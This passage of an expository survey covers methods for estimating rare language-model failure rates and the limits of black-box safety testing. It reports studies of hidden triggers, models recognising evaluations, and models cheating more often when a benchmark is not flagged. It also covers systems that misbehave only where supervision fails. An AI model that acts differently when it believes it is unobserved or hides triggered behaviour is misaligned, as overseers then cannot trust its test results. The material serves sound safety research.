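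The forecast, made by fitting a line to the top ten scores, was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. When 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000, the line's forecast was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

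Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets a single reply,

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The chance of at least one failure during deployment can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance of at least one failure is 86%. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude for deployments of up to 500,000 prompts.

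Most customers can't see token probabilities, so they would have to estimate elicitation probabilities by repeating each prompt. Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 replies per prompt and checking the replies for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would have an elicitation probability above 50%. But sampling 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 queries. A prompt that leads to a failure one time in 3,000 will usually produce none in 100 replies, so its estimated probability will be zero and it will have no score to plot.

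The forecast depends on ten prompts, so a different test set can change it considerably. Jones and colleagues also tested it only on simulated deployments. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would be a million-fold extrapolation, far beyond anything they checked.

A more basic problem arises if the dangerous prompts aren't extreme versions of ordinary ones. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a trigger that makes the model fail every time. A sample of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly contain no such prompt. The ten highest scores will come from ordinary prompts, so the line will be the same as for a model without the trigger.

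### Sampling from an altered model

When a failure is a rare reply to a known prompt, a tester with white-box access can estimate its rate by importance sampling, which means altering the model to give that reply more often and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful reply one time in 10,000, and an altered version gives it one time in ten. Out of 500 replies from the altered version, about 50 will be harmful. Since the alteration made each of them 1,000 times more likely, each counts as 0.001 of a failure. That gives 0.05 failures in 500 replies, or 1 in 10,000, which is the original model's rate. With 500 replies from the original model, the tester would have seen no failures 95% of the time.

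In general, let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives reply y, and Q(y) the probability that the altered model does. With k replies from the altered model, the estimate is

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,h(y_i),$$

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. The altered model produces each reply with probability Q(y), which cancels the Q(y) in the denominator, so the estimate is right on average however the tester altered the model. The only condition is that the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can.

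Angell and colleagues alter a model by steering it: they take the difference between its average internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, and add a multiple of that difference to its activity as it writes. If the altered model is too different from the original, the correction factors vary widely. To limit this, they can blend the two models' probabilities at each token, or use the altered model for only the first few tokens. They choose the settings using 10% of the prompts.

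Angell and colleagues report that the method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The evidence is strongest for more common failures, because the comparison values came from 10,000 plain replies per prompt. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that many replies contain one failure on average, and none 37% of the time. They left out prompts for which plain sampling found no failures. They also report some estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which are too low to check by plain sampling.

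An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst paraphrase.

They therefore combined both kinds of rarity, using estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst elicitation probability among the other 70%. The predictions were good, but the test was fairly easy because the split was random, so nearly every request had paraphrases in both groups.

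### Rarer failures and hidden forms

Steering requires examples of the failure, which are hard to collect when the failure is very rare. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the model's weights step by step to raise a related quantity that they can measure on any reply. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, this quantity might be the probability of issuing a delete command. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original.

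They tested the method on two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and on more than 300 events with known probabilities as low as one in a billion. The method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for the rarest events in their simplest setting, which concern whether certain tokens appear, even counting the work of altering the model. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller model, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16.

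Reichherzer and colleagues measure how much fine-tuning (additional training, here to prevent a failure) reduces the failure's rate. They compare the model's token probabilities before and after fine-tuning, and push the model in the opposite direction until it fails often. In one example, a model trained to compare passwords securely failed in 124 of 1,024 replies (12.1%) when they pushed it 4.5 steps beyond the original model, where one step is the size of the change made by fine-tuning. They also use the token probabilities of those failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes. If the rate's natural logarithm falls by 1.7 per step, the rate for the fine-tuned model, 5.5 steps back, is 12.1% × e^(−9.35), or about 1 in 95,000.

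The slope of 1.7 is only for illustration and may not stay constant over all 5.5 steps. In practice, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and each estimate used at most about 1,000 labelled replies.

All these methods can miss a form of the failure that the alteration doesn't make more common. Suppose a model fails one time in 10,000, half the time by giving harmful advice openly and half the time by hiding it in a story. The altered model gives the advice openly in one reply out of ten, but hides it in a story only once in ten million. A batch of 1,000 replies will almost certainly contain only the open form, so importance sampling will estimate about half the true rate. About one batch in 10,000 will include such a story, which gets a correction factor of 500 and raises the estimate above 50%. The estimates are right on average, but each one is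 either too low or far too high, and nothing in a batch without a story shows that a form of the failure is missing.

This also happens with real models. Reichherzer and colleagues found that importance sampling worked best on short expressions, which could fail in only one way. On longer pieces of code, which could fail in several ways, its estimates were sometimes far off, and extrapolating from the trend in the failure rate was safer.

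### Failures with no milder form

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and spends more effort on replies that seem likely to end in failure. Liu and colleagues pause a batch of replies at intervals and group them by how likely they seem to fail. They copy the likelier ones, discard some of the others, and adjust the weight of each remaining reply so that the final estimate is still right on average.

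Suppose a reply must pass through six stages to end in a one-in-a-million failure, and one reply in ten passes each stage. The tester starts each stage with 1,000 partial replies. About 100 pass, and the tester copies those to make 1,000 for the next stage. After 6,000 partial replies, the tester can multiply the six success rates to estimate the probability of the failure. With plain sampling, the tester would need three million complete replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

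Copying promising replies saves queries only if the tester can tell which replies are promising before the failure occurs. Otherwise, as with the combination lock, the tester copies replies at random and the estimate will nearly always be zero.

The other methods also need cases where the failure is less rare. The forecast needs prompts that sometimes cause it, and importance sampling needs an alteration that makes it more common. Importance sampling for a single prompt can also be misleading even when its estimate is accurate. If the failure requires a trigger that isn't in the prompt, its probability for that prompt is close to zero, but the estimate doesn't show how often the failure occurs when the trigger is present.

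Some failures may have no milder form because the model avoids showing one. UK AISI's research agenda *Probabilistic Methods* gives the example of an AI system that intends to subvert human supervision and misbehaves only where supervision will fail. The 3/m rule still holds in that case because it doesn't depend on what the failure looks like, but the tests must be drawn from the same distribution as real use.

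### Estimates from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, hopes to estimate the probability of a failure without seeing one, by analysing how the model computes its outputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define the task as estimating the probability that a model's output has some property, given a precisely defined distribution of inputs, even when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling.

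"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested several methods on small transformers that always choose the most likely next token. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The paper found the true probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs, while each method could use only as much computation as about 65,000 runs.

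Some of the methods search for inputs that produce the token and use importance sampling to correct for the search. Others, called activation extrapolation, record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimate how often that activity would reach the level that produces the token. One of these splits each record into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then pairs every such part with every remainder. This gives over four billion artificial records from 65,000 inputs, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

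Both kinds of method did better than plain sampling, and searching for inputs did best. That ranking depends on how errors are scored. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule didn't work for estimates of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using known true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment, which is impossible when the true probability is unknown. Searching for inputs often found nothing for the rarest tokens and so gave an estimate of zero. The method that recombines records tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

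Parulekar and Liu's own method also copies promising cases, but it copies the model's internal activity instead of text. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average, but their accuracy varied more from token to token. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, the older method scored better because it tended to overestimate.

Wu and Hilton also show where searching for inputs must fail, using a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a 40-bit hash of the prompt equals a certain value. No prompt is closer to the trigger than any other, so a search is no better than guessing and may need a trillion attempts. But someone who found the hash function inside the model could estimate the probability of misbehaviour as 1 in 2^40 without knowing any prompt that triggers it.

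ARC has since produced a method that runs no inputs through the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues study simple layered networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. They describe the inputs by their averages, correlations and some higher-order corrections, then calculate how each layer changes these numbers, ending at the output.

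They tested this on the probability that an output exceeds a threshold, in networks with four layers of 256 units. With about the computation needed for 5,695 samples, the relative error was under 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000. Plain sampling would have a relative error of about 1,000%, compared with 100% for always estimating zero.

These results don't yet apply to trained models. The method assumes that only simple correlations between units matter, which is a good approximation for wide networks with random weights. Training can create more complicated patterns, such as a planted trigger. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that the next step, keeping the estimate accurate as training changes the weights, will be much harder.

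In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate. The method would also have to handle real user prompts, which, unlike Gaussian inputs, don't follow a simple formula.

Mike notes that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code except how it responds to inputs. If someone did this to a neural network, analysing its weights would be no better than testing it as a black box. ARC therefore plans to watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. An auditor who receives only the finished model can't do this.

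## Properties that queries cannot settle

The 3/m rule bounds a model's failure rate in real use only if the tests come from the same distribution as that use. Otherwise, a tester can send a million queries and learn nothing about the failures users will meet. Other questions stay open because answering them would take too much computation, because the answer doesn't affect the model's outputs, or because no algorithm can answer them for every model. These obstacles have different causes, and some have remedies, though people often merge them into the claim that testing can never show a model to be safe.

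### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyzes what can go wrong when testers and users send different inputs. For example, a self-driving car might be tested on data that contains hardly any snow, then used by an owner who drives only in a snowy region.

Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, here snow, and δ the much larger share of real inputs that contain it. Let L be the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger, where harm runs from 0 to 1. A tester draws m random inputs from the test distribution, sees the outputs, and estimates the average harm in real use. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

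$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The proof compares two cars that are identical except that one fails in snow:

1. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the tests includes snow. The two cars then have the same record, so the tester gives the same estimate for both.
2. The true averages differ by δL, so this estimate is wrong by at least δL/2 for one of the cars.
3. If each car is equally likely, a tester who has seen no snow is therefore wrong by at least δL/2 at least half the time. Multiplying the three factors gives the bound.

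Suppose one test drive in 10,000 includes snow, half of all real drives do, and the faulty car fails on every snowy drive and no others, so L is 1. The bound on the error is 11 percentage points after 1,000 test drives. It falls to 0.6 points after 30,000, because by then the tests have probably included some snow. The number of tests needed depends on ε, as it did for rare failures in general, and the size of the error depends on δ.

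### Testers who choose their inputs

The obvious remedy is to drive the car in snow, and the first bound doesn't cover a tester who can do that. Srivastava's second bound is for adaptive testers, who choose each input after seeing the earlier outputs and can submit anything they like. To make that freedom useless, the proof picks the trigger at random. Every possible input has probability ε of being a trigger, so the tester's next query is no more likely to hit one than any other, and m queries hit one with probability at most mε. The expected error in the worst case is then at least

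$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

With the same ε, L and 1,000 queries, this bound is about 0.002 percentage points, some 5,000 times smaller than the first, because δ has dropped out of the formula. If every input is a trigger with probability ε, then triggers are on average as rare in use as in testing. A tester who made no queries and assumed there was no trigger would be wrong by only about 0.01 percentage points on average. Srivastava acknowledges in a remark that the bound depends on ε for this reason, but the abstract's general claim that black-box testers can't reliably estimate the risk goes well beyond what this theorem supports.

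A trigger can be common in use and still hard to find for a tester who can try any input only if the people sending the real inputs know something the tester doesn't. Suppose an attacker plants a random trigger and puts it into half of the inputs the model receives after release. The same argument then gives a bound of (δL/4)(1 − mε), which is again 11 points. Snow isn't such a trigger, because any tester can think of it.

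Under cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours escape every efficient query method.

### An unequal comparison

Srivastava also argues that looking inside the model gets around these limits. The white-box tester in the paper has a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and guesses whether the trigger is present. If the probe recognises a share α₁ of triggers and correctly clears a share α₀ of other inputs, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the average harm to within r with probability 1 − η, it is enough to collect

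$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from real use and as many from the tests. For γ = 0.8 and r = η = 0.05, that is about 61,700 of each.

But the black-box testers in the paper never see inputs from real use. A tester with such inputs doesn't need a probe and can simply run the model on them and average the harm. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that the paper also uses, this takes ln(2/η)/(2r²) samples, or about 740. The theorem therefore shows the value of data from real use, not of white-box access. A probe might still help a tester who has no such data, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

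These bounds all apply to models built to be as hard to test as possible, and Srivastava says they don't imply that ordinary trained models are this hard to test. Researchers have to measure whether real models respond to features that are rare in tests and common in use. The most worrying candidate is any sign that a conversation is real rather than a test.

### Can language models recognise a test?

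Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether someone had a genuine need for the output, and counted the answers that pointed to a test. The chance that a random test transcript got a higher count than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. All three companies have since released newer models, so today's best score is probably higher. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents.

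The scores depend on the method. Choosing the questions separately for each model raised the score by up to 0.08, and which model had written the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in how much the real transcripts seemed like tests. Li and colleagues also have to assume that the models answer honestly, an assumption nobody has tested.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found a much sharper divide between tests and real use at OpenAI. When they gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

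If a model misbehaved exactly when it took a conversation to be real, these figures would put δ at about 95% and ε between 0 and 1.1%. If ε is 1.1%, about 270 tests would probably include one that the model took to be real, but if ε is zero, no number of tests would. However, the labels came from a separate review of the finished record, and a model halfway through a task has less information for judging whether the conversation is real.

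It is hard to disguise a test from a model. In *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, researchers edited scenarios that Claude 3.7 Sonnet easily recognised as tests of scheming, but the edits made the scenarios only modestly more convincing.

### From recognising a test to acting on it

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study that measured the compliance gap, the difference between settings in how often a model goes along with requests, in 25 models. Only five had a gap above 1%.

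Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work, the opposite of what people fear. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring changed the results substantially, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective, so some of the poor test results may come from models misunderstanding what the tester wanted.

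Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that gave it the chance. Adding one line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). The result comes from a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a benchmark that is easy to recognise as one could understate the newer model's cheating rate by a factor of about five.

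In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to review transcripts from an automated audit of the related Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, a judge linked the model's internal treatment of the situation as a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found almost nothing in Anthropic's report about whether those choices made the model look better or worse. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes one set of scheming tests in which reasoning about being in a test made a model look better, since removing that reasoning could increase its covert actions.

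Testers can't rely on a model to mention that it has noticed it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that a model called Beam remarked on being in a test about as often in its developers' safety tests, apart from one on jailbreaks, as in real use. The report adds that the absence of such remarks is no evidence that a model is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports that caution, because in all six models it covers, a simple classifier that read the internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones better than chance.

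### Testing on real conversations

A developer can reduce the difference between tests and real use by building the tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They count how often the new model misbehaves. Because the inputs come from real use, ε is close to δ, and a common trigger will soon appear in the tests. If half of all real conversations contain the trigger, a random sample of ten will include at least one with it 99.9% of the time.

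GPT-5.2 showed signs of test awareness about as often in these replayed conversations as in real ones, within a factor of 2.6 on all three measures. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the method had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the types that a set of deliberately difficult prompts also covered, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

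Some forecasts were badly wrong. The researchers predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, but the true figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering could reduce.

Replaying conversations doesn't help with very rare failures, because a sample of a million will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. The sample also can't include uses that people will invent only when they have the new model. Only the developer has the private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

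### The cost of a realistic test

An agent is harder to test than a chatbot because it also sees files, websites and the results of its own actions. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests have to allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. *The Argument*, a web page from the same line of research, conjectures that convincing tests are harder to build for more complex tasks. To do a complex task, a model needs a lot of accurate information about its surroundings. A tester who invents those surroundings has to make every detail consistent, because the model could recognize the test from a single inconsistency, such as a date that contradicts the news.

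How easily a made-up request passes for a real one depends on the task. *Entanglement*, another page from the project, contrasts holiday tips with a tax return. Someone who wants tips can name a country, mention that they like hiking and leave out the rest, so a made-up request looks normal. A tax return comes out wrong if a single invoice is missing, so a vague request for help with one would look suspicious.

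The conjecture is unproved, and nobody has stated it precisely. *Open Problems* says the researchers lack a satisfactory definition of the least information a task requires, and haven't settled what it means for a model to be unable to tell a test from reality. They have sketched, but not built, an experiment in which software alters web pages to convince an agent that the date is a week later than it is. A way to make convincing tests for a broad class of complex tasks with few resources would refute the conjecture.

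Williams and colleagues did something close to that for coding agents inside OpenAI. They had one language model imitate the agent's tools and another judge which run in a pair was real. The judge mistook the imitation for the real run 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no help. This rose to 49.5% when the imitating model also had the original run, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge that couldn't tell the runs apart would be wrong 50% of the time.

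This doesn't refute the conjecture, because nearly all the detail was real. *Entanglement* itself suggests that leading AI companies might be able to build convincing tests by using their actual situation. It would be harder to do this for a situation that hasn't happened yet, such as a war between China and the United States in which one side asks a model for help, because there would be no records to replay.

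### Facts that make no difference to the outputs

Suppose one model recognises every test but always denies it and never acts on it, and another can't recognise tests at all. If the two give the same outputs on every input, no tester can separate them with queries, even one with unlimited time and perfectly realistic tests. The argument is short:

1. The answer to a query depends only on the input and on the function the model computes (or, if its replies are random, on their probabilities).
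2. Two models that compute the same function therefore give the same answers to any series of queries, including one in which each query depends on earlier answers.
3. A tester who sees only the answers must reach the same verdict on both.
4. If a claim is true of one model and false of the other, that verdict is wrong for one of them.

Claims about a model's goals or reasons are testable only through the behaviour they predict. One person might say that a model refuses to help with fraud because it cares about the victims, and another that it refuses only to avoid retraining. These explanations predict different behaviour when the model has good reason to think nobody will find out. A tester can try to create that situation, though making it convincing is difficult. But if two explanations predict the same output on every possible input, no query can favour one over the other.

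Such a difference may not matter in a model that never changes, but it can matter when developers keep training the model, because two models with identical outputs can respond differently to the same training. The function 3 max(0, x − 2) from the section on neural networks can also be written as 3x − 6 + 3 max(0, 2 − x). At x = 5 both versions give 9. Suppose a developer takes one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, to move that output towards 10 (using half the squared error and a step size of 0.01). In the first version, the unit is off at x = −10, so the output there stays at zero. In the second version, the step changes the 3x − 6 part, which applies to every input, and the output at −10 becomes −0.49. No query made before the training could have shown which version the developer had.

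Real models have limited size and have to answer in limited time, which rules out many mechanisms. Suppose a model with a trillion 16-bit weights multiplies ten-digit numbers. There are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of such numbers, and the weights have room for at most about 240 billion products, or one in 300 million. If the model gets even one randomly chosen product right, the tester can be almost certain that it is doing some kind of calculation rather than looking up a stored answer. Response times narrow the possibilities further, since a reply that arrives within a second can't come from a method that needs an hour.

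Outputs can be good evidence about a model's mechanism if the tester knows the model's size and speed. But these limits rule out only mechanisms that are too large or too slow. Several compact methods of multiplication, for example, all give the same products. A small addition to a mechanism, such as a rule that applies only after a particular password, also takes hardly any space or time. To choose among the remaining mechanisms, the tester has to look inside the model or make a further assumption, such as that training tends to produce simple mechanisms.

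### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers make the stronger claim that alignment is undecidable, so even someone with the model's complete code couldn't verify it. The claim rests on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on the outputs a program gives for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

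Take the property of never printing the word "launch", and suppose someone has a checker that always gets it right:

1. Choose any program P.
2. Write a new program Q that runs P and, if P ever finishes, prints "launch". Q does not show anything that P prints.
3. Q has the property exactly when P runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on Q therefore reveals whether P ever finishes. By Turing's result, which also ruled out a general way to compare idealised RNNs with automata, no such checker can exist.

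Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, including programs that can use unlimited memory and run forever. It doesn't make any particular program impossible to check. Anyone can see that a one-line program that prints "hello" never prints "launch". The checker in this argument reads the code, so the theorem doesn't describe a weakness of black-box access, and it gives no number of queries.

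A deployed language model accepts a limited number of tokens and rounds its numbers, so it has finitely many possible inputs. Someone could in principle check them all. The obstacle in practice is the number of prompts, not undecidability.

### Three arguments that alignment is unverifiable

Three papers from 2026 build on Rice's theorem or related results. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite their own code. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next change. Having a second AI system supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would also need verifying. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the question is decidable for one fixed, finite system, though deciding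 it may take an enormous amount of computation.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) acknowledges that Rice's theorem, taken strictly, doesn't cover deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite precision. For these models, Agarwal relies on the NP-hardness of verifying a ReLU network, which is a result about computing time. The paper's main result is that no verifier can be sound (never approving a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned one) and fast all at once, though any two are possible together. An exhaustive solver is sound and complete but slow, a method that covers only a limited range of inputs can be sound and fast, and a verifier that approves everything is complete and fast.

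Agarwal's main example doesn't support the result well. A model reads a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if it is above a threshold, and the model counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Agarwal notes that thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 look the same unless the tester queries a number between them. But a tester who knows the definition of "aligned" would query 0.05, which gives the right verdict for every threshold except exactly 0.05. The paper's numerical bound avoids this problem by fixing the definition only after the tester has chosen the queries. The single-exception class would have been a better example, because it has no such clever query.

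*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) starts from a different theorem, which Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin showed that every sound proof system has a limit n such that it can't prove that any particular string has complexity above n. If it could, a short program could search through the system's proofs until it found one showing that some string has complexity above n, then print that string. The string would then have low complexity, contradicting the proof.

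Hasan encodes a model's input, its output and a safety rule as one string, and proves that, for large n, no proof system can establish both that the string follows the rule and that its complexity is above n. This result comes entirely from the impossibility of proving that the complexity is above n, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that some complex but safe outputs can never be certified. For example, if the rule is that a reply must have at most 1,000 words, a verifier can count the words, however complex the reply is.

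### Building systems that can be verified

Rice's theorem applies to a verifier that has to handle any program it receives, but developers can choose which programs to write. Gumbau Mezquita reports a proposal by Melo and colleagues (2025) to restrict AI systems to finite designs that are certain to halt, for which alignment becomes decidable. He objects that a certificate for one such system does not cover what the system might turn itself into. But a developer can forbid self-modification, check the system again after each change, or accept only changes that come with a proof. The paper discusses several such restrictions and argues that each has a drawback, such as slower verification or less freedom for the system to change.

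A developer can also make one property easy to prove without understanding the model. Suppose an agent's commands all pass through a short filter that discards any command to delete a file, and the agent has no other way to reach the files. To prove that the agent never deletes anything with such a command, an engineer needs to examine only the filter and the connections around it. The proof holds for every prompt and hidden trigger. Hasan similarly recommends that each output carry a proof that it follows the rule.

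A customer with only black-box access can't inspect the filter, so they would have to trust the vendor or ask for evidence such as a zero-knowledge proof. The approach also works only for rules that someone can write down exactly, such as "never send a delete command", and not for ones like "act in the user's interest". Even an exact rule can leave gaps, since an agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it.
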